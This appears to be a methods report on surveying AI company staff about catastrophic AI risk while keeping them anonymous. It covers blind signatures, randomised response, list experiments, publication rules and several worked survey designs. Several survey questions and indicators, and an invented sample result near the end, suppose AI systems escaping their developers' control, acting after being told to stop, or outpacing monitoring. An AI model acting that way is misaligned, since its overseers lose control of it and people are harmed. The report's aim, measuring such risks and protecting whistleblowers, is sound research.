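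Some employees have more to lose than others. A dismissed worker on an H-1B visa, which ties a foreign employee to a sponsoring employer, generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the United States. Staff with unvested shares can lose a large sum. People in small safety teams may know the most about dangerous tests, but a leak is easiest to trace to them. Jacob Coxon and Jasmine Wang signed the July statement under their own names, and by early October Coxon had resigned and Wang had been dismissed. Nothing public links either departure to the signature, but a colleague deciding whether to answer a survey might still notice the coincidence.

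An organiser can estimate how much fear affects the result by randomly splitting a staff list in half and sending each half a different invitation. One promises ordinary confidentiality, and the other offers a method that prevents even the organiser from linking names to answers. If 8% reply to the first with a median risk estimate of 5%, and 16% reply to the second with a median of 9%, fear has probably been keeping worried people silent. If the second invitation gets more replies but the median stays the same, the people who stayed silent probably held much the same views as those who replied.

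## Confirming that respondents are insiders without learning who they are

A promise to hide respondents' identities even from the organiser's own team is hard to keep. The organiser has to know that every respondent works at the company, because otherwise the answers may come from campaigners or the company's press office. But most proof of employment also identifies the employee.

An answer is anonymous if nobody, including the organiser, can connect it to a person, and confidential if the organiser can make the connection but promises to keep it secret. An organiser who has never held a list of names can't be forced to produce one, whereas confidentiality depends on the organiser's honesty and security, and on the courts. Boston College promised former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland that it would keep their recorded interviews secret until they died. In 2011 US prosecutors, acting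 for the British authorities, subpoenaed the recordings, and the college eventually had to hand some over.

Employees of AI companies have reason to want anonymity they can check for themselves rather than a promise of it. The forum post *Call on AI Companies*, which urges the companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, quotes a demand for a "verifiably anonymous process".

If a survey is anonymous, its organiser can't send reminders only to people who haven't replied, compare respondents with non-respondents, or give more weight to good forecasters. Many organisers settle for confidentiality, meaning that they know who the respondents are but don't reveal it. In February 2026, staff of Google and OpenAI signed a letter asking their leaders to refuse the Pentagon's demands on surveillance and autonomous killing. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’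 with Anthropic* reported over 450 signatures, all from verified current employees and about half of them anonymous. The anonymous share was about twice that of July's "Pacing the Frontier" statement. Whoever verified the signatories probably learned who the anonymous ones were. According to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), the organisers said they had no ties to any AI company or political group, which is somewhat reassuring but still requires trust.

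### What each employment check gives away

| Check | Who can learn the employee's name | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code sent to a work address on request | The organiser and the employer | The company's mail server records the message |
| Code sent unasked to every work address the organiser can find | Nobody, if the organiser doesn't record which code went where | The company can read the codes and use them itself |
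| Link passed on by a trusted contact | The contact | The contact's friends are over-represented, and they can forward the link |
| Single-use token from a separate party | The party that issues it | The issuer and the organiser could compare records |
| Cryptographic proof of membership | Nobody, if the software works | Few employees can check the software |

A work email address is the easiest proof to collect, but it is also the riskiest for employees to give. If an employee asks for a code, the employer's server will hold a message from the survey organiser, with its time of arrival. Sending an unrequested code to all 5,000 staff removes that clue, and employees can copy the code by hand and enter it at home. But the company could block the messages or use the codes to answer in its employees' place. To catch such misuse, the form should let people report that someone has already used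 their code.

Recruiting respondents through trusted contacts leaves no record on company systems. If a contact passes one link to 30 colleagues, the organiser learns only that an answer came through that link. But the contact knows all 30 names, and the colleagues probably share some of the contact's opinions.

A separate party, such as a law firm, can check a payslip and issue a single-use token. The law firm then knows names but not answers, and the organiser knows answers but not names. If the firm recorded who received which token, the two could still match them. A blind signature, which the cryptographer David Chaum invented in the 1980s, prevents this:

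1. The employee's device creates a random number and disguises it mathematically.
2. The law firm confirms the person's employment and signs the disguised number without being able to read it.
3. The device removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on a number the firm has never seen.
4. The organiser checks the signature and accepts each number only once.

Timing can still reveal who gave an answer. If the firm signs one token at 3:00 and the organiser receives one answer at 3:05, the match is obvious. The firm should finish issuing tokens before the survey opens, and the organiser shouldn't store the time of any answer. The firm will still have a list of everyone who asked for a token, but it can make that list less revealing by encouraging staff to collect a token whether or not they plan to answer.

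Some cryptographic proofs need no issuer. In a ring signature, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Yael Tauman described in 2001, an employee combines their own private key with the public keys of, for example, 300 colleagues. Anyone can confirm that one of the 301 people signed, but not which one. The colleagues don't have to help or even know. Many software engineers have published suitable keys on the code-sharing site GitHub, but recruiters and lawyers mostly haven't, so this method would leave them out. A variant attaches a tag that is always the same for the same signer, so researchers can detect duplicate responses without learning names.

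Another approach uses the digital signatures that company mail servers add to outgoing messages. An employee can prove they hold a signed message without revealing the address on it. The organiser also has to stop people from answering more than once. A tag derived from the address would reveal repeat answers, but anyone with a staff list could compute the tag for every address and identify the respondent. If the tag is derived from the message instead, someone with ten messages can answer ten times.

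Cryptographic methods give the strongest protection in theory, but they require a nervous employee to install unfamiliar software and trust a stranger's explanation of what it does. A single bug could also expose everyone who used the software.

### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's survey

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a non-profit that supports AI company staff who want to raise concerns. Its 2026 survey is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It asks what concerns staff know of, what stops them from speaking up, and which channels they could use. The core part takes five minutes and an optional extension takes ten. Respondents can skip any question, including the one about who employs them. Coventry University's ethics board approved the survey.

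AIWI doesn't ask for a work email. It relies on four weaker checks:

- It controls where the links go, which gives a first indication of who is answering.
- It looks for odd patterns in how people complete the form and move through it.
- It asks "trivial" questions that only people inside these companies should be able to answer.
- After the survey closes, it removes answers that contradict one another in ways that suggest bad faith.

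Together, these checks would probably stop a casual prankster. A former employee or an outsider with a friend at the company could pass all four, while a new hire might fail the trivia. Questions that only one team can answer would also narrow down who the respondent is.

AIWI's privacy promises are inconsistent. It promises "no metadata collection" and says it records no data, but it also says it monitors "metadata on survey completion", which requires collecting some. AIWI may mean that it keeps page timings but no IP addresses or cookies, which would be a reasonable compromise. Employees deciding whether to risk their jobs should not have to guess, so AIWI should list what it stores, for how long, and who can see it.

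Letting respondents withhold their employer's name may protect them less than it seems to. In *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, said that an earlier survey had a public link as well as a separate link for each company, which AIWI spread through its network. Someone who arrives through a company's link has disclosed their employer before answering anything. If the 2026 survey uses links in the same way, AIWI should tell respondents.

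AIWI suggests that staff who want to book an interview use an email alias. One option it lists, adding "+survey" to a Gmail username, leaves the original username visible. Another, Apple's Hide My Email, generates a random address that hides the person's identity from the recipient.

AIWI plans to publish a report, but its *Research and News* page did not list one as of late July 2026, so there are no results yet to show how many people the four checks turned away. Koch reported that over 90% of respondents to the earlier survey could not name a whistleblower support organisation, and that 55% worked at companies that claim to have an internal whistleblowing policy but did not know it existed. None were confident that the government would understand or act on their concerns. Respondents who came through AIWI's own network probably care more about whistleblowing than their colleagues do, so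 their colleagues may know even less about the available help but may also distrust regulators less.

### A pledge with names held back

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a forum proposal from May 2026, describes a pledge in which researchers would promise to stop work on AI capabilities for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier company signed the same promise. They would sign with their real names, and the pledge site would check where they work. Until the threshold was reached at every company, the site would keep the names secret and publish a running count for each company under a label such as "Org A".

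The author wants to survey staff first, to find out whether any version of the pledge would attract them. Both the survey and the pledge require checking employment, and the author has no real solution for this. The author does not think there is "a zero-risk way to authenticate a work email address", which is correct for any check that sends a message through the employer's own server.

The stored names are a bigger danger than the email check. A list of people willing to walk out would be valuable to an employer, and if the threshold is never reached, the site could hold it for years. The site should delete everything by a set date. Encryption could also make early disclosure impossible. Callisto, a US non-profit for survivors of sexual assault, encrypts reports so that its staff can open them only when two people name the same perpetrator. A pledge site could similarly keep names encrypted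 until N people sign.

Labels such as "Org A" would do little to hide which company is which. In akrolsmir's copy of the July statement, Anthropic has the most signatories, followed by OpenAI, Google and Meta, and observers would guess that the pledge counts came in a similar order. If a count rose by one the day after an employee argued with a manager, the manager might conclude that the employee had pledged. Updating the counts once a month, rounded down to the nearest ten, would prevent that.

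Survey organisers can promise to publish a company's result only if at least 30 of its staff reply, and to delete the answers otherwise. That protects the first few respondents, who would be the easiest to identify.

### Randomised response

An organiser can also make each answer ambiguous, so that a leaked answer would prove little about the person who gave it. Stanley Warner proposed the first such method, randomised response, in 1965. Each respondent uses a private random device to choose between a statement and its opposite, then says only whether the chosen statement is true.

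A survey might ask whether respondents agree with the statement "I think there is at least a 10% chance that an AI system will escape its developer's control and cause serious harm by the end of 2029". Each respondent tosses two coins in private. If both land tails, which happens a quarter of the time, they respond to the opposite statement, that the chance is below 10%. Otherwise they respond to the original. The organiser sees a "yes" but doesn't know which statement it refers to.

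Let P be the probability of getting the direct statement, λ the share of all respondents who say yes, and n the number of respondents. The estimated share who hold the view is

π = (λ + P − 1) / (2P − 1)

and its standard error is

√(λ(1 − λ) / n) / (2P − 1)

If 400 people take part, P is 0.75 and 40% say yes, then π = (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.50 = 30%, with a standard error of about 4.9 percentage points. If the same 400 people had answered directly and honestly, the standard error would have been 2.3 points. Matching that precision with randomised response would take about 1,830 replies. At a reply rate of 8%, the organiser would have to invite almost 23,000 people, more than the 16,000 whom LinkedIn lists at Anthropic and OpenAI together.

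In return, each respondent gets some deniability. If 30% of staff hold the view, an employer who obtains one person's "yes" should raise their estimate of the chance that this person holds it from 30% to 56%. With P set at 0.6, the estimate would rise only to 39%, but the standard error would grow to about 12.5 points.

Randomised answers protect respondents less each time a question is repeated. A person who answers yes in all four waves of a survey, with new coin tosses each time, has a 97% chance of holding the view. In a repeated panel, the form should save the first randomised answer on the respondent's own device and send the same one each time, unless the respondent's opinion has changed. Google's engineers used a similar method to collect statistics from Chrome users.

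The technique protects individual respondents, but it can still expose a company's secrets. If the question is whether staff took more than an hour to stop a model, and the estimate comes out at 90%, anyone who sees the result learns the company's secret, even though nobody can tell who revealed it.

### List experiments

In a list experiment, respondents report how many statements are true of them, without saying which. A random half of the sample sees three harmless statements, such as "I joined the company in the past two years", "I have used a competitor's model this week" and "I cycle to work". The other half sees the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I think my company should stop training more capable models". If the first half reports an average of 1.9 true statements and the second half 2.2, the estimated share who agree with the sensitive statement is 2.2 − 1.9 = 0.3, or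 30%.

People find this easier than coin tosses, but the result is much noisier. With 200 people in each half and a typical spread in the counts, the standard error is about 9.6 points. Matching the precision of 400 honest direct answers would take about 7,000 replies, which is more than the number of staff LinkedIn lists at Anthropic.

The design also fails for anyone to whom every statement applies, because a count of four out of four reveals the sensitive answer. The organiser should therefore include one statement that is true of very few people, and two that are rarely true together, such as having joined recently and having managed a team there for five years.

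### How the two techniques did against known answers

Researchers have tested both techniques in cases where they knew the truth, and the results conflict. Gerty Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues (2005) pooled six studies in which researchers knew each respondent's true answer. On average, 38% of answers were wrong under randomised response, compared with 49% under ordinary questioning.

Bryn Rosenfeld, Kosuke Imai and Jacob Shapiro (2016) compared survey results with the official count from a 2011 vote in which Mississippi rejected an anti-abortion amendment to its constitution. People were reluctant to admit how they had voted, and when researchers asked them directly, far too few said they had voted against it. The list experiment came closer to the official count, and randomised response came closer still.

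Marc Höglinger and Ben Jann (2018) got a less encouraging result online. They had 6,505 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk play dice games in which cheating paid, then asked whether they had cheated. No version of randomised response they tried did better overall than a direct question. One version got more cheaters to admit it, but it also led honest players to report cheating, presumably because they misunderstood the instructions or answered carelessly. The Mississippi comparison could not have detected such errors because it compared only totals.

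List experiments have a similar problem. Patrick Kuhn and Nick Vivyan (2022) used them in two countries to ask whether people had voted, then checked the official records. Respondents miscounted so often that asking directly gave fewer errors overall, even though some people lied.

The online studies look more like a survey of AI company staff, who would answer alone on their own devices. But the dice players risked nothing by confessing, while an employee might lose their job, and the benefit of hiding an answer should grow with the risk. Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues found that randomised response helped more on more sensitive topics. It makes sense to use randomised response only where fear is likely to distort direct answers, and to test it in the same survey.

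One test is to include a statement that is true of almost nobody, such as having been born on a particular date. The estimate should be close to zero, and an estimate of 10% would show that people are ignoring the coins. People who always say no to be safe, whatever their coins show, make the estimate too low. If a tenth of the 400 respondents do this, the share of yeses falls from 40% to 36%, and the estimate drops from 30% to 22%.

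### How published results identify people

Even an anonymous survey can expose someone's answer when the organiser publishes the results. Suppose the mean estimate of 25 respondents is 10%, and the organiser also reports that the 24 who are not managers gave a mean of 8%. Each group looks large enough to protect its members, but the two means together reveal that the manager answered 25 × 10 − 24 × 8, or 58%.

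A unanimous result can reveal individual answers, just as subtraction can. If six people on a seven-person testing team reply and the organiser reports that all six put the risk above 10%, an employer that knows who took part learns each respondent's view without matching any answer to a name. On a team that small, the employer can easily guess who took part.

Extreme values can identify respondents because they usually describe only one person. *AI and the Future of National Security*, the report of a confidential survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, gives the respondents' longest government career as 42 years. Few people who work on AI policy have served that long, so a knowledgeable reader could probably name some candidates. The report gives no individual answers next to that figure, so the harm is small, but "over 20 years" would have been enough. Exact probabilities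 can also identify people. If an employee has told colleagues that the risk is 3.7%, they could easily find that person's answers in a published file.

Written reasons are more likely than numbers to reveal who a respondent is. Arvind Narayanan and colleagues (2012) trained software on the writing of 100,000 bloggers and gave it unsigned samples from some of them. It picked the right author more than 20% of the time. An employer has a much easier task, since it has only a few thousand possible authors to consider and holds years of their emails. Language models have since made such comparisons easier.

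The facts in a respondent's written reasons can also identify them, whatever the writing style. AIWI recounts that OpenAI looked for the source of a leak by building a version of ChatGPT with access to internal Slack messages, emails and documents, and comparing these with press reports. A survey respondent who writes "the third test was the one that scared me" may reveal that they were one of eight people in a particular meeting.

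### Rules for publication and deletion

Some of these rules cost the organiser useful detail, so the organiser should fix them before inviting anyone and print them in the invitation.

- Publish a figure for a group only if at least ten of its members replied and at least 50 people belong to it. Merge smaller groups. Employee surveys commonly use a minimum of five or ten replies, but the number of people who could have replied matters as much.
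- Before publishing two figures, check that the groups behind them differ by at least ten people. This stops anyone from finding a single answer by subtraction.
- Publish answers in bands, such as 1% to 5%, with no highest or lowest value. If everyone in a group falls into one band, merge the group with another.
- Never publish insiders' written reasons in their own words. One person rewrites each reason in plain language and removes dates, project names and test results. Another person, who has not seen the original, tries to work out who wrote it.
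- Delete the link between a code and an answer as soon as someone uses the code, and delete the original text once the paraphrase is ready. Backups must follow the same schedule.

A language model running on the organiser's own computer can paraphrase the comments without sending them to an AI company, whereas pasting Anthropic employees' comments into Claude would send them to Anthropic. A small model on the respondent's device would be better still. It could suggest a neutral version for the respondent to edit and send, so the original would never leave the device.

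Members of a Delphi panel should read every comment in full, so that a facilitator can't drop inconvenient arguments. Paraphrasing weakens this safeguard. On a panel that includes insiders, the organiser should paraphrase everyone's comments, including those of academics, because paraphrasing only some would reveal which comments came from insiders. Each author, identified only by a code, can then check that the new version keeps their argument.

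Deletion has to be routine to be lawful. In the United States, an organiser who expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant records, so deleting answers after a company's lawyer has written could itself be an offence. If the organiser announces in advance that the original text will be deleted within 30 days, it will usually be gone before any lawyer writes. An auditor cannot recheck the raw answers after that, so the organiser can bring the auditor in during the 30 days.

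## Matching the method to the question: three worked choices

Protecting respondents limits the choice of method. For example, an organiser can't track the accuracy of anonymous respondents over time, so someone who plans a prediction poll and later promises anonymity has to start again. It's safer to settle the constraints first, then compare the accuracy of the remaining methods.

Before choosing a method, the organiser should check that asking people is the right approach. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used expert judgment in reactor safety for decades, yet its *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* favours collecting data wherever possible. If a regulator can read a company's incident log, it shouldn't ask staff to guess what the log contains. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Expert Elicitation Task Force White Paper*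 (2013) also advises against elicitation when a problem is more political than technical.

### Five questions in order

1. **What exposure can respondents bear?** This comes first because an organiser can't undo a dismissal, and a more accurate estimate doesn't compensate the person who lost their job. If written reasons or a lasting account could identify respondents, only an anonymous survey remains.
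2. **Does the question settle in time?** Polls and markets need an outcome within about two years. The answer depends only on the wording, so the organiser can check it before recruiting anyone.
3. **How many qualified people would take part?** The organiser can count them only after deciding on privacy, because the conditions affect who agrees. In NRC's pilot projects, workshops became hard to manage with more than six or seven experts giving judgments. A written Delphi panel can take dozens. In the Good Judgment Project, order-book markets did worst with fewer than 100 traders.
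4. **Who would gain by distorting the answer?** The remedy depends on the numbers. With 500 respondents, the median will absorb a dozen liars, but with six the organiser has to check each person's interests.
5. **Which remaining method is most accurate?** This comes last because the measured differences are small. Choosing better forecasters improved accuracy about three times as much as choosing polls over markets. Among structured panels there is even less to go on. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, compared five procedures used in health care and found little or no empirical evidence for preferring one to another.

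The table rates the four methods. "AI" means that researchers tested or observed the point on AI questions or among AI staff, "elsewhere" means that they tested it in another field, and "argued" means that it is based on reasoning alone. None of the accuracy entries is based on a forecast of an AI catastrophe, because no such forecast has come true or can yet be ruled out.

| Method | Accuracy | Resistance to manipulation | Participation | Confidentiality |
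|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Wording and scale can swing answers about extinction. AI | The median withstands a few liars but not a large campaign. Argued | Quick to answer, but only 4–15% of researchers did. AI | Can be anonymous. Methods that disguise each answer had mixed results. Elsewhere |
| Prediction poll | Best record on questions that settle within months. Elsewhere | Scores punish lies, though only slightly for small probabilities. Argued | Half the experts left a four-month tournament. AI | The organiser has to link each person's answers. Argued |
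| Prediction market | Close to polls on short questions. Elsewhere | Small pushes to thinly traded prices lasted for weeks. AI | Few people trade on AI dangers. AI | Trading can cost staff their jobs. AI |
| Delphi panel | Usually beats a simple average of separate answers. Elsewhere | False feedback moved panellists' answers. Elsewhere | 79% finished three rounds. AI | Writing style can identify an author. Elsewhere |

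Money and time can also rule out a method. EPA's own elicitations cost between $200,000 and $2 million. Its estimates for the preparatory steps, from defining the problem to choosing the experts, total 11 to 20 months if none overlap. The IDEA protocol is faster. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, allows two weeks to four months for preparation and two to six weeks for the elicitation. EPA warns against saving money by dropping the steps that control bias, because without them an elicitation may be no better than a cheaper method.

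### A yearly estimate from insiders

Suppose a public safety institute wants to ask insiders each year how likely they think it is that an AI system will escape its developer's control and cause serious harm by the end of 2029. Insiders can't safely give reasons, hold a prediction market account or win prizes for accuracy, which leaves an anonymous survey. But no one can challenge a weak argument or clear up a misunderstanding in a survey, so the institute should pass the results to a Delphi panel of outsiders.

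A university runs the survey, because some staff will distrust a government body. It sends the same invitation to every work address it can find at the main AI companies. A law firm checks that people work at these companies and issues them single-use tokens with blind signatures, finishing a week before the survey opens. If 2% of the roughly 26,000 people LinkedIn lists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI teams reply, the university will have about 525 responses. It gives $50 to a charity from a fixed list for each response.

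The form takes ten minutes and asks for:

- the lowest plausible probability, the highest and then a best guess, in the order that the IDEA protocol uses
- the same three figures for an escape in the next 36 months
- the probability that an escape happens by the end of 2029 and stays secret
- the probability of nuclear war by the same date, to show whether a respondent is pessimistic in general
- the obstacle most likely to prevent the harm, from a fixed list
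- the respondent's employer and broad type of work
- whether their estimate has risen, fallen or stayed the same since last year
- whether anyone urged them to answer

The 36-month question is needed because the main question's window shrinks. If the risk were constant and people gave 6% at the start of 2027, they should give about 4% a year later, when only two years remain. Readers might mistake that fall for growing confidence. To protect respondents, the form has no question about incidents and no comment box.

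The university weights each company's answers by its share of total staff so that the company with the highest response rate doesn't dominate. It publishes the pooled median and the distribution in bands, but no results for named companies, because a jump at one of them could reveal an incident there.

The outside panel has 22 members: eight AI researchers and evaluators, six specialists in cybersecurity and incident response, and eight superforecasters. They answer in three written rounds over ten weeks. In the first round nobody sees the insiders' figures, because people tend to anchor on any number they see. A random half of the panel sees them in the second round and the other half in the third. Suppose insiders say 9% and the panel starts at 3%. If the half that sees the insiders' figures in the second round moves to 5% and the other half stays at 3%, seeing the figures has raised that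 half's estimate by about two points. With 11 people in each half, only a large effect will stand out from chance.

Panellists also forecast the two public indicators, an independent evaluator's findings and reported escapes, whose outcomes will be known at the end of 2027. They earn prizes for accuracy and say in advance how each outcome would change their main estimate. By the second yearly panel, the institute can see who forecast the indicators well and whether panellists changed their main estimates as they had said they would.

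Keeping insiders off the panel also resolves a conflict with nuclear practice. The NRC wants experts who have no conflicts of interest and are willing to be named alongside their judgments, and it advises against using employees of the companies it regulates unless nobody else has their knowledge. AI insiders are an extreme case of that exception, and most can't be named. With two groups, the panel can meet the nuclear standard while the insiders remain anonymous. The institute should publish both results without averaging them.

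The other designs fail for these reasons:

- A market would need insiders to trade, which their employers forbid, and the long wait for a payout would distort its price.
- A prediction poll of insiders would need lasting accounts, and its prizes would look like personal gain from confidential information.
- A Delphi panel that included insiders would collect the written reasons most likely to identify them.
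- Paying insiders according to how well their answers match other people's would penalise the one person who had seen something alarming.

A rough first-year budget is $320,000: $60,000 for the law firm and secure software, $26,000 for donations, $53,000 for eight hours of each panellist's time at $300 an hour, $160,000 for a team of two and $20,000 for peer reviewers. The institute should pick the reviewers before the panel, since EPA doesn't allow panellists to review their own work and the field is small. The first year's work will take about eight months, and later years will take less time because the contracts and wording will already exist.

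Some results would show that the design had failed. If several people report that someone else has already used their token, the employment check is broken. If turnout halves in the second year, staff have probably stopped trusting the promise of anonymity. If insiders give higher odds than outsiders for nuclear war, by as wide a margin as for an AI escape, the survey is measuring insiders' pessimism rather than their private knowledge.

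### A board with ten days to decide

A company's board has ten days to decide whether to release a model and wants to know what staff really think. Exposure is again the main constraint, but here staff may fear their own managers, whom the board relies on for information. Many staff also own shares that would rise in value if the release succeeded.

"Should we release it?" mixes a forecast with a value judgment. The board should ask about them separately, because two employees can agree on the danger and disagree about how much is acceptable. Suppose 400 people have worked on the model. All of them get these questions:

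1. If the company releases the model as planned, how likely is a serious safety incident within 90 days? (Lowest, highest and best guess.)
2. How likely is it if the company delays for 60 days to make the listed fixes?
3. Do you favour release now, release after the fixes, or no release?
4. Do you know of a test result that the board may not have seen?
5. What is your main reason? (At most 100 words.)
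6. Did you hold anything back because you feared that someone would identify you?

The board defines a serious incident by the company's own severity scale, and an outside auditor decides whether one has occurred. If managers decided, they could avoid a "yes" by grading the incident as minor.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | The board approves the wording. It tells staff in writing that they may draw on confidential information and that nobody will try to identify them. |
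| 2 | An outside law firm hands out sealed codes from a shuffled pile and keeps no record of who took which. |
| 3–5 | Staff answer on their own devices, on a site the firm controls. |
| 6 | The firm rewrites the comments to hide their authors. Six outside experts, bound by confidentiality agreements, receive the results and the model's test reports. |
| 7 | Each expert makes a private estimate. They question the heads of testing and security together, then estimate again in private. |
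| 8 | The firm writes its summary, and the experts correct it. |
| 9 | Directors read the report and can send questions to respondents through a mailbox that works with the same codes. |
| 10 | The board decides. |

The survey follows the advice of Soares and colleagues for urgent decisions by collecting individual judgments, weighting them equally and skipping repeated rounds. The six experts follow a shortened version of IDEA. The board needs these experts because staff may share blind spots, and because the experts can ask the head of testing about something a junior engineer was afraid to raise in person.

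Rewriting the comments may remove the details that would help the board most, such as which test went wrong. The firm should give the board the general point and use the mailbox to ask the author for permission to share the details.

Suppose 240 of the 400 staff reply and 132 of them, or 55%, favour release now. Support among all staff could be anywhere from 33%, if every non-respondent opposed release, to 73%, if they all favoured it, so the board can't claim that a majority of staff want release. The board should also look at the answers from the 60-strong testing and security group, who are closest to the evidence. If the median estimate of the probability of a serious incident is 10% among all respondents but 30% among the 36 who replied from that group, the difference is more important than the overall figure.

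A Delphi study would take about three months, which is far too long. An internal market could run within ten days, but new company markets tend to be too optimistic, and this one would let the release team profit from its own decisions. A prediction poll can't reward anyone before the board meets, but the board can still score the staff's median forecast 90 days after each release without knowing who said what. After about ten releases, the board will have some idea of how far to trust these forecasts.

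The whole exercise would cost roughly $100,000, including $54,000 for six experts at $3,000 a day for three days. Ten days is enough only if the company has prepared, since EPA allows three to five months for contracting alone. The board should hire the law firm, choose the experts and pilot the form on a minor release well in advance.

The exercise has failed if fewer than half the staff reply, if more than one in ten say they held something back, or if the experts find an alarming test result that nobody mentioned in answer to question 4. In the last case, staff either didn't know about the result or didn't dare to mention it. The firm should report straight to the directors, because an executive who wants the release could soften the summary. The company shouldn't later show the results to a regulator as proof of safety. EPA advises against using a quick internal elicitation for a decision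 that needs better evidence.

### Monthly tracking of near-term indicators

A prediction poll best suits a public body that wants to follow AI danger month by month. Such a body can use outsiders and questions whose answers will soon be known, so it can choose a method mainly on accuracy. Sarma and colleagues argue that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s, and recommend tracking several leading indicators at once. LEAP already surveys its experts monthly, and its fourth wave asked about AI research and development, company valuations and data-centre building, according to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

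The body recruits 40 forecasters, 25 with a strong record and 15 specialists in AI, security or biology. They forecast 12 indicators, such as:

- the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete alone
- the best score on a test whose questions the evaluator keeps private
- the number of serious incidents a named regulator records
- published reports of an AI system acting after its developer tried to stop it

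Each indicator has one question about the next three months and one about the next twelve, which makes 24 questions a month. Each forecaster answers a random half, so every question gets about 20 answers. That should be enough. On the ForecastBench questions that *AIA Forecaster* analyses, the median of about eight superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.111, compared with 0.145 for the median of about 49 members of the public. The median also beat the mean in both groups, slightly for the superforecasters and by more for the public.

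Forecasters answer privately, see the group's median and reasons, and have a week to revise. The body pays each forecaster $100 a month, plus prizes that depend on how far their score beats the median participant's. It publishes the median for the first year. Once enough questions have settled, it can test whether giving more weight to the more accurate forecasters improves the results. Forecasters use pseudonyms in public, but the body knows who they are and asks about their financial interests. It doesn't recruit current staff of AI companies, since accepting a prize could breach their contracts.

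Language models can take over some of the work. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), AI agents wrote and settled 1,499 forecasting questions. Expert forecasters judged about 8% of a sample too flawed to use and had milder objections to another 17%. A person checked 100 of the settled questions and found that the agents had got four wrong. At that rate the body would settle about one of its 24 questions wrongly each month, and so misjudge some forecasters. A person should therefore approve every question and check every outcome. Models can also forecast the same questions, with their forecasts kept as a separate series, as on the AIRO dashboard.

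The body should decide beforehand which changes in the forecasts will make it act. Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing long-timeline assumptions when AI can complete software projects that last several weeks, or automates more than half of AI research. The body might also agree to reconvene the safety institute's Delphi panel within a month if the median odds for an indicator double. If each of the 24 questions has a 5% chance of a false alarm each month, the body will see more than one a month on average. Requiring the jump to last for two waves would cut that to fewer than one a year if the errors in successive waves were independent. The errors won't be independent, because the same forecasters answer both times, but the requirement will still help.

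A market is the closest alternative, since a three-month delay hardly distorts prices. But it would need enough traders for two dozen small questions, and it identifies good forecasters less reliably than polls do. A one-off survey produces no track record. A three-round Delphi study would still be running when the next month's questions were due, so it is better used only after an alarm.

The poll would cost about $370,000 a year: $250,000 for staff, $48,000 for monthly payments, $42,000 for software and checking, and $30,000 for prizes. By the end of the first year, 120 three-month forecasts will have settled, but they cover only 48 separate outcomes because the periods of consecutive forecasts overlap. That is enough to reveal large errors but not to rank the forecasters precisely.

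The clearest sign of failure would be a median forecast no more accurate than assuming nothing will change, a baseline that forecasters in the 2022 tournament found hard to beat. Another would be an indicator that crosses its threshold without the forecasts having risen first. The indicators will also need replacing, because leading AI benchmarks often become too easy within two years. The body should publish each old indicator alongside its replacement for at least three months.

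### Reporting the result

EPA's white paper warns that caveats tend to wear away as people repeat an estimate, until it has the same standing as a measurement. Journalists will quote one sentence, so the organiser should put the event, the date, the group and the spread into the same sentence as the central figure. The rest of the report should follow these rules:

- Print the exact question, including the exclusions and the source of truth, next to the result.
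- Give the number of people invited, the number who replied, and the range the result could take under stated assumptions about the rest.
- Show how many people gave answers in each band, such as below 1%, 1–5%, 5–20% and above 20%. For a rare event, the share above 20% may matter more to a decision than the median does.
- For panels, publish the first-round spread as well as the last.
- Give the main reasons on each side, including the reasons of people far from the median. NRC asks that significantly different views be reported separately, so that analysts can test what follows if the minority is right.
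- State who paid, who had a stake and which steps of the plan changed.
- Say when the estimate expires and what would make it out of date sooner. NRC asks its panels for this, and for AI a new model may be reason enough.
- Say which decision the estimate is for. Jackson and colleagues point out that a rough estimate may be good enough for ranking safeguards but not for enforcing a risk limit, which may need cautious, upper-end figures.

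With invented results, the safety institute's opening paragraph might read as follows:

*Staff of three AI companies who answered an anonymous survey in May 2027 gave a median chance of 6% that an AI system will escape its developer's control and cause at least $1 billion in damage by the end of 2029, but one in five put it above 20% and one in four below 1%. About 525 of 26,000 staff replied (2%), so the figure may not represent their colleagues. A separate panel of 22 outside experts gave 3% before seeing this result and 4% afterwards. Three panellists stayed above 20%, mainly because they expect AI agents to gain access to payment systems faster than companies can learn to monitor them.*
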